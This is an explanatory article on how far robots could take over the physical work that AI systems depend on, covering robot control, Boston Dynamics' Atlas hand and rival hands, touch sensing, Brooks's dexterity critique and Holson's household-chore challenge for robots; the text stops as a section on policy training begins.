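# Robot hands, robot repair and whether AI could run without human labour

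## What physical work AI depends on, and what a robot needs to do it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software that runs on physical machines. The large systems run in data centres, buildings full of computers with their own power equipment and cooling. People build the data centres and replace parts that fail, and other people run the power stations, chip plants and mines that the data centres depend on. Robots already do some physical work in industry, mostly as fixed arms in factories. Companies have also begun to sell humanoid robots, which have a head, two arms and usually two legs, and which their makers intend for a much wider range of jobs. How far AI could run without human labour depends on how much of this physical work robots can take over, including making and repairing the robots.

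Suppose nobody came to work tomorrow. What would stop the computers, and in what order?

Electricity would probably fail first. Alan Weisman, a journalist who wrote a book about the sudden disappearance of humanity, said in Scientific American's *An Earth Without People* that the power would be among the first things to go, because many nuclear and coal plants have fail-safe switches that shut them down if nobody is monitoring them. Plants that kept running would soon need more fuel. Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?* notes that gas and coal stations need a continuous supply, and that water pumps need both power and operators. The cartoonist Randall Munroe considered when the last electric light would go out, and Neatorama's *Without Humans, How Long Will the Lights Last?* (2024) gives the same order, with sources that rely on fuel deliveries failing first and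 more automatic ones lasting longer. None of this was about data centres, and Weisman's interview dates from 2007, when solar and wind supplied much less of the world's electricity. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might keep running for a good while. But most draw on the public grid, and their usual backup is a diesel generator, which somebody has to refill.

Even if the power stayed on, pumps, fans, power supplies and memory in the data centre would wear out. With nobody there to swap in spares, the data centre would decline slowly, since it can lose many machines and keep working. The AI systems would need new chips once the spares were gone, or if the systems were to grow. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the supply chain: specialised mines yield high-purity quartz, factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers,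 and lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, help turn the wafers into chips. Someone then has to build the buildings to hold the chips and the power sources to run them.

Transport and many easily forgotten jobs connect all of these layers. In Cotra and Lee's published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee mentions the people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and move through crawl spaces to connect it. As a rule, the further a layer is from the running computer, the longer its loss takes to matter. A quartz mine could stand idle for months before any data centre ran short of chips, while a tripped power plant matters within seconds.

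### How a robot works

Any robot that took over one of these jobs would work in a loop. Sensors measure the robot's own position and its surroundings, a computer turns the measurements into commands, and motors carry them out. The movement changes what the sensors measure, and the loop repeats many times a second. Roboticists call the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands a policy.

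Engineers used to write that program by hand, with equations for a simplified version of the robot's body. Now they mostly train a neural network instead. For walking and balance they use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries movements in a simulation and is adjusted to favour those that score well. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) credits new motors as much as the software. Sangbae Kim of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) says that a robot controlled by a trained network breaks when it makes a mistake or hits something if it has conventional motors. Kim's motors give way like a spring when the robot is knocked. Their force is also nearly proportional to the electric current, so the robot's computer can work out from the current how hard a joint is pushing.

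For the other parts, a specification that the chipmaker NVIDIA published in June 2026 is a fair guide. It describes a humanoid for university laboratories, nearly 6 feet tall and weighing 150 pounds. The body has 31 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its joints can move. Each five-fingered hand adds 22 more, for a total of 75, so well over half are in the hands. The robot has cameras in the head and on the wrists, a unit that tracks its own motion, and touch sensing in the hands. Each arm is rated to carry 7 kilograms. The battery holds a little under one kilowatt-hour and lasts about three hours, so an eight-hour shift would need three full charges. That battery life implies an average draw of about 320 watts, of which the onboard computer can take up to 130.

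A bigger battery does not easily extend a robot's running time, because the added weight makes the robot use more power. The Hindustan Times describes building robots as a set of such trade-offs. A more dexterous hand also costs more, for example, and simple pincers may be enough for the task. The next humanoid that NVIDIA presented, in October 2026, was smaller. According to NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough* (2026), it weighs 40 kilograms and lifts 3 kilograms with each arm.

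### Why running is easier than picking up a can

Roboticists distinguish between locomotion (moving the robot itself) and manipulation (moving or changing objects by contact). They have made very uneven progress on the two.

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than the men's world record of 9.58 that Usain Bolt set in 2009. The next day another robot of the same model ran 8.64, the Associated Press reported in *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). A year earlier the fastest robot had needed more than 20 seconds. Yet Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that works on picking up and handling objects, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that it is very difficult for a robot to do something as simple as picking up a Coke can. Companies can train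 a robot to do one specific task with enough effort. It is harder to train one to pick up any can, anywhere, whether it is full, empty, wet or dented, and a repair robot would have to handle that kind of variation.

The difference is in what the robot touches. Brian Machado, who runs the company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most other tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything." A running robot's foot strikes the ground hard, but the ground is much the same at every step, and the makers know the robot's body in detail, so a simulation can come close to the real thing. A can is harder to simulate because it slides when a finger brushes it, it can dent, and the liquid inside moves. A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water would each respond differently.

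Small errors also cost far more in contact than in free air. Roboticists have had a method for dealing with this for more than 40 years: they program an arm to behave as if an imaginary spring and shock absorber connected it to its target position. In the simplest form the arm pushes with a force

F = k(x₀ − x) − dv

where x₀ is the target position, x the actual position and v the speed, while k sets the stiffness of the spring and d the strength of the shock absorber. Take a fingertip at rest whose target lies 2 millimetres inside the surface of an object, because the robot's estimate of the object's position was slightly off. With a stiff spring of 10,000 newtons per metre it presses with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag. With a soft spring of 200 newtons per metre it presses with 0.4. In free air the same error would put the finger 2 millimetres out of place and do no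 harm at all.

Making every spring soft would make the arm imprecise, and most tasks need softness and precision at once. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, gave Quanta Magazine the example of writing on a whiteboard, where the arm should be soft in the direction of the board and stiff along it. Someone has to know in advance where the arm should be soft and where it should be stiff, and this changes with each new task. The learned systems that roboticists now use for manipulation mostly avoid the problem. A vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, largely learns to move between positions, with little explicit control of force. Moving slowly hides much of the problem, which is part of the reason Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid, is slow when it grasps car parts but moves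 like a gymnast when it touches only the floor.

Simulated practice also helps less here. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* describes a "reality gap", in which friction, soft materials or odd lighting can make a real robot fail at a task that is easy in a simulator.

It is still unclear how much it matters that robots lack a sense of force. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American that robots can judge force from camera images by seeing how a rubber fingertip or a knife bends, and that this works much better than he had expected. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, was also surprised by how much robots could do using position alone. But Parada and Kuindersma both accept that such workarounds will not give robots all-purpose dexterity, and Kuindersma thinks useful autonomous humanoids are impossible without proper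 control of force.

### Moravec's paradox and the blind gymnast

In 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that computers did well at chess and intelligence tests but could not match "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's later summary: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

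Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) argues that people find physical skills effortless, and misjudge how complex they are, because hands and balance evolved over a very long time while an ability for calculus had almost no time to evolve. People also cannot put these skills into words. Nobody has written down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, so that information is missing from the text that models learn from. On this account, the paradox is mostly due to a shortage of data and should fade as companies record more robots at work. The company Generalist provided some support for this in August 2026, when it announced that its latest model could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. But Parada thinks even an internet's worth of recorded positions would very likely leave work to do, because people feel the forces when they open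 a bottle and most robots do not.

Moravec's sentence listed mobility among the things that are hard for machines. Walking and running have since become much easier for them, so the paradox describes what machines could do at one time rather than a permanent limit. Locomotion is still not fully solved, however. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Digit, the humanoid made by Agility Robotics, could handle any stairs or doorway, the company's co-founder Jonathan Hurst answered, "Not reliably."

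Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls the trap of judging robots by their stunts the "blind gymnast" problem. The Hindustan Times explains that a simulated robot can repeat a movement a vast number of times in seconds, so robots quickly become excellent wherever the simulation matches reality. They then perform impressively, like a gymnast doing a practised routine blindfolded, but fall over when an unexpected kerb or small child is in the way. Developers can add random obstacles to the simulation, but this only helps with obstacles they thought of.

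Robots can also learn a wider range of movements. The researcher Siyuan Huang, whom Robotic Gizmos quoted in March 2026, said that most extreme robot stunts came from overfitted policies, which are tuned so closely to particular movements that they fail at others. Huang was presenting OmniXtreme, a single policy that can perform many different flips. This is real progress in robot acrobatics, but a robot that can perform many routines still needs to see obstacles such as kerbs.

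### Three levels of independence

A robot can do a job once, do it reliably for months, or do it with no people anywhere in the robot's supply and repair chain. These are very different levels of capability, but reports of progress often fail to distinguish them.

A video can show that a robot did a task once, provided that nobody was steering it. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, is common in demonstrations. According to Understanding AI, it is pretty clear that human operators controlled the Optimus robots that served drinks at a Tesla event in 2024. At the Beijing games, a little over 40 per cent of the events required robots to act fully autonomously, according to SBS (2026). Teleoperation can still show what the hardware can do. Russ Tedrake of MIT points out that today's hardware is incredibly capable when a human brain controls it, which suggests that robots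 are limited more by their control policies than by their motors.

A robot that can do a task once may not be able to do it reliably for months. If it succeeds 99 times in 100 and repeats the task 500 times a day, it will fail about five times daily. Each failure may require an intervention, in which a person helps, resets or repairs the machine. Longer jobs fail more often. If a repair takes 20 steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole repair succeeds only about 82 per cent of the time. Robots also suffer wear and damage. The sprinters in Beijing covered 100 metres faster than any human, but several then crashed into a padded barrier, staff had to put out the ones that were throwing sparks, and almost all of them left on stretchers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that a new technology rarely gets from a laboratory demonstration into a deployed robot in less than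 ten years, because it takes that long to find out how it fails.

A robot could pass that test and still depend completely on people. It might need a monthly visit from a technician with a spare motor, and both the factory that made the motor and the mine that supplied the metal might need human workers. Lee argues in the conversation with Cotra that robots may do 99 per cent of many jobs and still need a person on site for the rest, even if the site is a mine in Chile. Robots also add to what needs making and mending, since each one has its own motors, battery and chips.

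Cotra calls the far end of this scale "self-sufficient AI", meaning a set of AI systems and their supporting chips, power plants, factories and robots that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. The set would have to build new computers as well as keep the existing ones running.

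## Building a robot hand: Boston Dynamics' Atlas and its rivals

A robot needs some kind of hand to replace a failed power supply or plug in a cable. Boston Dynamics has redesigned the hand of its humanoid Atlas several times since 2023 and has explained many of its choices, so Atlas is a good example of what engineers have to give up to build a hand that can do a real job.

### From a clamp to four fingers

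In a 2023 video, Atlas had claws with one fixed and one moving finger, which Popular Science's *Boston Dynamics's bipedal robots can throw heavy objects now* described as designed for heavy lifting. Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Tries Out Inventory Work, Gets Better At Lifting* quotes an Ars Technica report that each claw had a single pivot and seemed to squeeze everything as hard as it could, wrecking a wooden plank that Atlas picked up. By early 2024, Atlas had three long fingers on each hand, each with a joint halfway along and able to bend both ways. The new hands looked much gentler.

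The next big change was an opposable thumb. According to Laughing Squid's *How the Gripper ‘Hand’ on the Boston Dynamics Atlas Humanoid Robot*, the engineers said their two-fingered GR1 gripper was good for light lifting, but they came to need a thumb and added one in the GR2. The GR2 had seven degrees of freedom, touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palm. heise online's *Three-finger gripper* reports that its swivelling thumb let three digits do much of what a five-fingered robot hand can do. The engineers gave up likeness to a human hand mainly to make the gripper tougher. In Boston Dynamics' *ask a roboticist meet karl*, one of them explains that the hand has to handle heavy objects and survive being hit on a table by mistake.

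Boston Dynamics changed the hand again for the production Atlas it showed in Las Vegas in January 2026. RoboHorizon's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Got New Hands and We Have So Many Questions* (2026) found the new hand more traditional than its predecessor, whose fingers could bend backwards.

The hand that Boston Dynamics presented in autumn 2026 has three fingers and a thumb, with 13 degrees of freedom. The thumb has four and each finger has three (Фокин, 2026, *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*). These joints let Atlas turn an object in its hand, catch it when it slips, and hold a drill while pressing the trigger.

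Atlas's hand has no little finger. To find out what the hand would lose without one, members of the team strapped their little fingers to their ring fingers for a day and noted what they could no longer do. They concluded that the finger was not worth three more motors. They also considered the extra power, bulk and points of failure, according to Infobae's *Este robot humanoide mueve las manos como un humano* (2026). The hand is slightly larger than a person's and on average stronger. The team avoided the thin cables that many rivals use to move the fingers, because cables stretch and snap. The motors sit in the joints instead, and a technician can replace each motor block separately, according to KultureGeek's *Boston Dynamics redessine la main d'Atlas pour préparer sa production*. The company is preparing to make up to 100,000 hands a year, which would be enough for 50,000 new robots,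 or fewer robots and a large stock of spares.

### Why small motors are a problem

Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour at Boston Dynamics, told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that hands are "a ruthless design trade-off". The journalist Dave Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, quotes the magazine's explanation that engineers who try to fit everything a hand needs into a human-sized hand end up with something very fragile or very expensive, and probably both. IEEE Spectrum concluded that for now such hands are only good for research and demonstrations.

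Much of this trade-off comes from the motors. Each extra joint usually needs another motor, and every motor has to shrink to keep the hand the same size. A small motor spins very fast but with little torque, so it needs gears.

Suppose a fingertip should push with 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag, and the tip is 8 centimetres from the knuckle. The turning force, or torque, at the knuckle is the force times the distance:

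τ = F × r = 10 N × 0.08 m = 0.8 N·m

Suppose also that a motor small enough to fit in the finger can supply 0.004 newton-metres of torque. The gears then have to multiply that torque by 0.8 / 0.004 = 200, even before losses, so the motor turns 200 times for each turn of the joint. Speed is not much of a problem, since a motor running at 30,000 revolutions a minute would still turn the joint at 150 revolutions a minute.

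The gears also make the finger hard to push back, because they multiply friction in the motor by 200. If it takes 0.0001 newton-metres to overcome that friction, the knuckle resists with 0.02, and the motor won't move until something presses on the fingertip with 0.25 newtons, the weight of 25 grams. The robot's computer can hardly detect a lighter touch from the motor current. The motor's inertia is multiplied at the joint by the square of the gear ratio, or 40,000, which makes the finger stiff in a collision. The gears then have to absorb the blow, and they are already under strain. If the last gear has a radius of 4 millimetres, its teeth carry 0.8 / 0.004 = 200 newtons whenever the fingertip pushes with 10.

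With a motor five times as strong, a gear ratio of 40 would be enough. The gearing would then multiply the rotor's inertia by 1,600 instead of 40,000, though the stronger motor's heavier rotor would cancel part of that reduction. Boston Dynamics made roughly this choice when it fitted fewer but more powerful motors. Infobae explains that the new hand's joints can give way in an impact, which protects the gears. Leaving out the little finger helps make this design possible.

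Better motors would ease the whole problem. Rich Walker, a director of the British hand maker Shadow Robot, said in Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* that the physics of motors limits dexterous hands. According to the same article, motor technology has undergone very little radical change in recent decades, apart from custom motors at a few humanoid companies.

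### Motors in the fingers or cables from the forearm

Engineers can also put the motors in the forearm, where they pull on cables that bend the fingers, much as the muscles in a human forearm pull on tendons. This tendon-driven design allows larger motors and keeps the hand light. But the cables rub against their sleeves, stretch slowly and go slack. As they age, the same motor position produces a different finger position, so someone has to tension and calibrate them.

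*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) surveys more than 40 hands of both kinds. The Wuji Hand, from China, has a motor for each of its 20 joints and weighs less than 600 grams. The cable-driven Shadow Dexterous Hand also has 20 independent movements, but it weighs about 4.3 kilograms, including the forearm that holds its motors. The humanoid makers 1X and Tesla also use cables. According to analyses of Tesla's patents, each forearm of its latest Optimus robot contains 25 motors. Cheaper hands often use rigid linkages, which tie several joints to one motor. These hands are strong and durable, but they are poor at shifting an object within the hand.

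The prices and lifetimes below come from makers and press reports that Pei collected, and a dash means that the survey gives no figure.

| Hand | How the fingers move | Degrees of freedom | Price | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuji Hand | motors in the hand | 20 | about $16,000 | over 300,000 grasps |
| Unitree Dex5-S | motors in the hand | 22 | about $6,500 | – |
| Linkerbot O6 | linkages | 6 | about $930 | – |
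| Shadow Dexterous Hand | cables | 20 | over $100,000 | – |
| 1X NEO | cables | 25, with wrist | – | – |
| Tesla Optimus V3 | cables | 22, plus wrist | – | – |
| DexHand021 Pro | cables | 22 | – | over 300,000 cycles |
| ORCA (open design) | cables | 17 | $1,500 to $6,100 | 10,000 cycles tested without failure |

The human hand is usually said to have about 27 degrees of freedom, and the best robot hands come close to that. The last few probably don't matter much. The electronics company Xiaomi examined 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom held objects stably 15 to 38 per cent more often than hands with 6 to 15, with little further benefit beyond 23. Xiaomi sells a hand with 21, which is a reason to treat its findings with some caution. A review of 125 research papers, which Pei also cites, found no benefit from human-like design for moving objects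 within the hand.

### How long a hand lasts

A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so hands rated for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps would last between one and two months. Pei warns against reading the ratings as replacement intervals, because makers test under different loads and define failure differently. The load seems to matter a lot. Companies that build hands into complete robots report that some popular models fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. The ORCA hand completed 10,000 cycles without a failure, which is a good result for an open design and equivalent to about one day of warehouse use.

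If a Wuji Hand lasted 300,000 grasps and could not be repaired, each grasp would cost about 5 cents. A warehouse robot would then wear out $430 to $530 worth of each hand per day, which is more than many warehouse workers earn. In practice, a repair would often cost less than a new hand, so Boston Dynamics' replaceable motor blocks could matter more than a fifth finger. Prices are also falling quickly. But Pei thinks that industrial use will require hands that last a million cycles under stated loads, and that durability, rather than the number of joints, is now what limits robot hands.

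Replacing hands every few months also requires a supply chain. A hand with many joints needs 16 to 20 motors, each 6 to 8 millimetres across, and a few European companies lead the market for them. Chinese motors cost 30 to 40 per cent as much but are still worse at the smallest sizes. One market tracker estimated that 19,200 dexterous hands were sold in China in 2025 and forecast 70,200 for 2026. A robot whose hands were replaced every two months would need six pairs a year, so the 70,200 hands forecast for 2026 would supply fewer than 6,000 robots.

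### How robots sense touch

Most tactile sensors work in one of three ways, and all of them turn the squashing of something soft into an electrical signal.

The cheapest kind of touch sensor, and the most common in mass production, is a piezoresistive skin. It contains a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, and a grid of wires measures the resistance at each point. Other skins measure how far a soft layer is squeezed, using either the change in capacitance between two electrodes or the movement of small magnets above a magnetic sensor. Magnetic sensors can also measure shear, the sideways pull that comes before a slip. A third kind uses a tiny camera inside the fingertip to film the back of a soft gel pad as objects press into it. These sensors give the finest spatial detail, so engineers use them for fragile objects, but the camera takes up room inside the finger.

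The humanoid robot company Figure states that its fingertips can detect forces as small as 3 grams, according to Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*. Sanctuary AI reports that its sensors can detect 5 millinewtons, or about half a gram. Koetsier's *Neo's amazing new hands* describes how 1X's hand can measure where an object touches a fingertip and whether it is about to slip, and can then tighten its grip. The hand is also washable, which is hard to achieve in something full of sensors.

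It is much less clear how long these skins last. Pei's comparison of commercial hands includes sensor counts and sensitivities, and cycle lives for a few whole hands, but no lifetime for any tactile sensor. Wear is likely to be a problem because the soft layer has to be on the outside, where it rubs against everything the robot handles. Gel pads scratch and tear, and rubber that is squeezed thousands of times a day slowly changes its response, so the readings drift. DH-Robotics seems to expect users to replace the sensors on its 13-joint hand, since they can do so without taking the finger apart.

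A robot without a skin can instead infer force from its motors or cables. One tendon-driven hand in Pei's survey estimates force this way to within 0.2 newtons, about the weight of 20 grams. That is precise enough to hold a screwdriver but not to feel a screw's thread catch. Tyler Habowski, who builds hands with 20 degrees of freedom, said in Koetsier's *robot hands* that it is very hard to fit 20 separate force sensors into one hand. Habowski's colleague Yonatan Robbins still argued for force control, because a hand with a 50 per cent error in force may keep hold of an object that it would probably drop with the same error in position.

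### Brooks's argument that robots are learning from the wrong data

Rodney Brooks thinks the industry has badly underestimated touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in autumn 2025, he starts from the business case for humanoids. They are supposed to step into existing jobs without anyone having to change the work, so they need hands about as good as ours. Researchers have been trying to build such hands since 1961, but factories still mostly use suction cups and pincers with two parallel fingers. Brooks argues that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

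Companies now hope to solve the problem with data. Figure and Tesla said in 2025 that they would train their robots largely on video of people using their hands. This approach follows the success of neural networks in recognising speech, labelling images and producing text, where training on large amounts of data worked better than decades of careful programming.

Brooks's main objection is that those successes also depended on engineers first converting the raw signal into a form that kept what mattered. Speech recognition relied on sound-processing methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep speech understandable over a wire. Image networks can recognise a cat wherever it is in the picture because their structure is modelled on the visual system of animals. Language models get text that has already been cut into meaningful pieces. Nothing comparable exists for touch. People have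 never developed a way to record, store, transmit and replay it, so nobody knows which parts of the signal to keep.

Video doesn't record the large amount of information that a human hand senses. The hand's hairless skin contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The four types of receptor differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons have their own sensors for stretch and force.

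To show how much people depend on touch, Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been anaesthetised, and she fumbles several times, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and has trouble turning one the right way round. She eventually lights a match, but it takes her four times as long.

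Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing. A policy only reacts to the current sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust it as they go. A robot might have to learn both the plan and how touch should change it. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

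### Can robots manage without touch?

The film of the matches may also be evidence against Brooks's argument. The woman lost feeling in the most sensitive patches of skin on her hand and still did a fiddly job, though it took her 28 seconds rather than seven. That delay might be acceptable for a repair robot working at night in an empty building.

Artificial limbs provide similar evidence. The split hook, which is more than a century old, has two curved metal fingers that the wearer opens by pulling a cable with a shoulder movement. It has no skin and only one movement, yet people who wear it dress, cook and use tools. People at Boston Dynamics experienced a milder limitation when they spent a day with their little fingers strapped. In both cases, people with a less capable hand could still do most of what they wanted, which suggests that much of human dexterity is in the brain.

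But none of these people lost all feeling. The woman with the matches could still feel with the rest of her fingers and sense the forces in her muscles. The wearer of a hook feels the tension in the cable and usually has another hand. They had also learned what matches and buttons are like over years of normal touch. The evidence suggests that someone who already has the skill can use it with little touch. Brooks's claim is mostly about acquiring the skill, which evidence from people with numb fingers cannot settle.

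Evidence from robots is more useful here, and it is mixed. Parada and Holson were both surprised by how well robots manage without a sense of force, which counts against Brooks. But in one project in Pei's survey, success rose by 25 per cent on average when researchers added touch-sensing fingertips to their robot hand. In another, 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves were more useful than 2 million hours of web video. This supports Brooks's view that the right data beats more data, but gloves also record finger positions much better than video does, so touch may not explain the result.

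Companies have also moved towards Brooks's position. Pei describes touch as a selling point of hands in 2026, and developers now train some models on tactile signals alongside images. But each maker uses different sensors in different places, so data from one hand is hard to reuse on another. Touch still has no standard sensor comparable to the microphone or the camera, which is close to what Brooks predicted.

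Simulation might offer a way round the missing recordings of human touch. A simulator calculates every contact force, so a robot can practise with touch without those recordings. Boston Dynamics designed its new hand with simulation in mind and has begun to transfer skills from simulation to the real hand. But the gap between simulation and reality is widest for these contact forces.

Another reply is to change the work so that simpler hands can do it. Brooks mentions that companies shipping goods to people's homes increasingly use soft packages, partly because suction cups can grab them easily. A data centre could similarly have large handles, connectors that guide themselves into place and racks with room for a gripper. This is a good answer to whether machines could maintain new buildings, and Brooks would probably accept it, since the essay criticises the idea of a humanoid that can work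 anywhere. It helps much less with existing power stations and factories, because for now people would have to rebuild them first.

### What a human operator can show about the hardware

When a robot fails at a task, the fault may lie in its body or in its policy, the software that controls it. Teleoperation helps to show which. If a person can do the task by steering the robot, the body must be good enough, so the fault is in the software.

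In Boston Dynamics' presentation of the new Atlas hand, the robot moved two golf balls around in one hand autonomously, but a remote operator controlled it when it used a drill, according to Mynet's *Boston Dynamics, Atlas'ın yeni ellerini tanıttı*. The operator also had it change the drill bit, which requires lining up small parts and pressing with the right force. The hand is therefore physically capable of the task, but the film gives no reason to think that Atlas can do it alone. Rodriguez agrees with Tedrake, and told the technology writer John Koetsier in *Boston Dynamics* that AI is now the main bottleneck for humanoids.

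A person operating a robot remotely shows only the minimum its body can do, because the controls get in the way. Operators usually cannot feel what the robot touches, and they struggle to direct each finger separately. In one user study in Pei's survey, operators using a camera-based control system never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type. With a better system, operators collected 3.2 times as many successful demonstrations as with one rival and 17.2 times as many as with another. A good control policy can go beyond its operators, because it does not have to imitate a human hand. According to KultureGeek, Atlas could learn movements that are impossible for human fingers.

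The test also doesn't measure wear. The operator only has to change one drill bit, so a hand that breaks on its fiftieth heavy grasp would still pass.

### Do the best hands match human dexterity?

The Economist said in December 2026 that the best robot hands match human dexterity. This is about right if dexterity means the range of positions and grips a hand can manage. The standard catalogue of human grasps has 33 types, and Pei lists several hands that can perform all of them, including one that costs less than $400 to build. The best designs also get full marks on the Kapandji test, which doctors use to check how far a patient's thumb can reach across the hand.

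However, these tests have become so easy that they no longer separate good hands from bad ones. One hand with 16 motors managed all 33 grasps, but its fingertips could press with an average force of only 2.14 newtons, about the weight of an apple. The tests also don't measure the sense of touch. Xiaomi's hand has 1,500 touch-sensing points, while human skin has about 17,000 receptors. This comparison is rough, because a camera behind a gel pad can pick out finer detail than a human fingertip can. But such sensors usually cover only the fingertips, while human receptors cover the whole inside of the hand.

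Robot hands fall furthest short of human hands in durability. A worker's hands last for decades of daily use, and they heal. The robot hands with the best published durability figures might need new parts after a month or two of warehouse work, and someone has to make and fit those parts.

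## The Humanoid Olympics: everyday manual tasks as a test of robot learning

Atlas can change a drill bit when a person steers it. Without an operator, a robot depends on its policy, and most of the evidence about policies comes from demonstrations that companies chose. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, formerly of Google X and now at OpenAI, published a list of 15 household chores and challenged other roboticists to get a robot to do them. The companies had no say in the list, so their results are more informative than most demonstrations.

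### Fifteen chores

That summer's robot games in Beijing had disappointed Benjie Holson, who wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that what people really care about is robots doing their chores. He also thought that videos of robots folding laundry gave viewers the wrong idea.

Robots learn to fold by imitation. A person steers the robot through the same 10 to 30 seconds of activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to copy the recordings. Folding suits this method well because it takes little force, the fingers only have to open and close, and a camera can see whether the grasp is good. Holson guessed that robots trained this way were accurate to between 1 and 3 centimetres, which is accurate enough to fold a towel.

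So he looked for tasks that broke one or more of these conditions. A key has to go into the lock much more precisely than that. A door needs a strong pull along an arc, and the hand tends to slip off if it pulls in any other direction. To spread peanut butter, the robot has to hold a knife firmly enough to push with it, and to wash a greasy pan, it has to get its hands wet.

The tasks came in five groups, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal. To win one, a team had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the task autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He expected teams to win some bronze medals within a month or two and silver and gold ones in the six months after that, while the hardest tasks might take a year or a year and a half. He thought hanging up a dress shirt was 3 to 10 years away.

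### Ten tasks in three and a half months

In December 2025 Physical Intelligence showed its robots doing 10 of the 15 tasks. For each task, the table below names a team that has demonstrated it.

| Group | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | self-closing push door (unclaimed in January 2026) | self-closing pull door (Physical Intelligence) |
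| Laundry | fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | hang up a dress shirt (unclaimed in January 2026) |
| Tools | clean a window (Physical Intelligence) | make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | use a key (Physical Intelligence) |
| Fingertips | roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | use a dog poop bag (Physical Intelligence) | peel an orange by hand (Xingdong Era) |
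| Wet work | wipe a counter with a wet sponge (Physical Intelligence) | clean peanut butter off its own gripper (Physical Intelligence) | wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

Physical Intelligence's robot could not complete the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Some reports credit the company with 11 tasks because its robot also peeled an orange, but the company did not count that task, since the robot used a metal tool, which the rules forbid. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era reported that its robot had peeled an orange by hand, and 35 per cent faster, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

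The robots were much less impressive in reliability and speed. On average they succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and completed 72 per cent of the task. Understanding AI reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. A medal requires only one good video, which takes about two attempts on average for a robot that succeeds 52 per cent of the time.

The training took surprisingly little data. The company taught the robot to turn a sock inside out with 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, and most of the other tasks took less than nine hours. This was only possible because the model had already learned from a large collection of other robot recordings. When the company used the same data to train a model that had learned only from images and text, that model failed at every task and got 9 per cent of the way on average.

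Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that the key and peanut butter tasks would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. He used to think that useful home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still gives no upper limit, because the same robot might fail with a different sock, on a different table or under different lighting.

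### The harder list

In January 2026 Holson published 15 more tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several of them need speed, which no task on the first list did. The robot has to catch a thrown egg, drive a nail flush with the wood using an ordinary hammer, and throw a yo-yo. Others need finer finger control, as in opening a granola bar, turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, or sorting a poker hand without showing the cards. Commenters had complained that robots in the first round waved the sponge about without really cleaning, so one task is to remove a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

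The list also includes longer jobs. To take out the rubbish, the robot must pull the bag from the bin, carry it through a door, down some steps and through a gate, put it in a larger bin and wheel that to the kerb. The hardest task may be putting a cover on a duvet, with a time limit of 46 minutes.

In early September 2026, more than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of these tasks, and no one seems to have claimed one by December. Robots had completed most of the first list within three months. This might mean that the new tasks are far harder, but companies also have less to gain from a second round of medals now that they have customers. A solution to the hammer task would be the most useful for repair work, because hammering requires a strong grip, speed and accuracy together, as do many jobs with a wrench or a crowbar.

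### How developers train a policy

Physical Intelligence's model π0.7, from April 2026, is a good example of how companies now train robots, because the company published the details.

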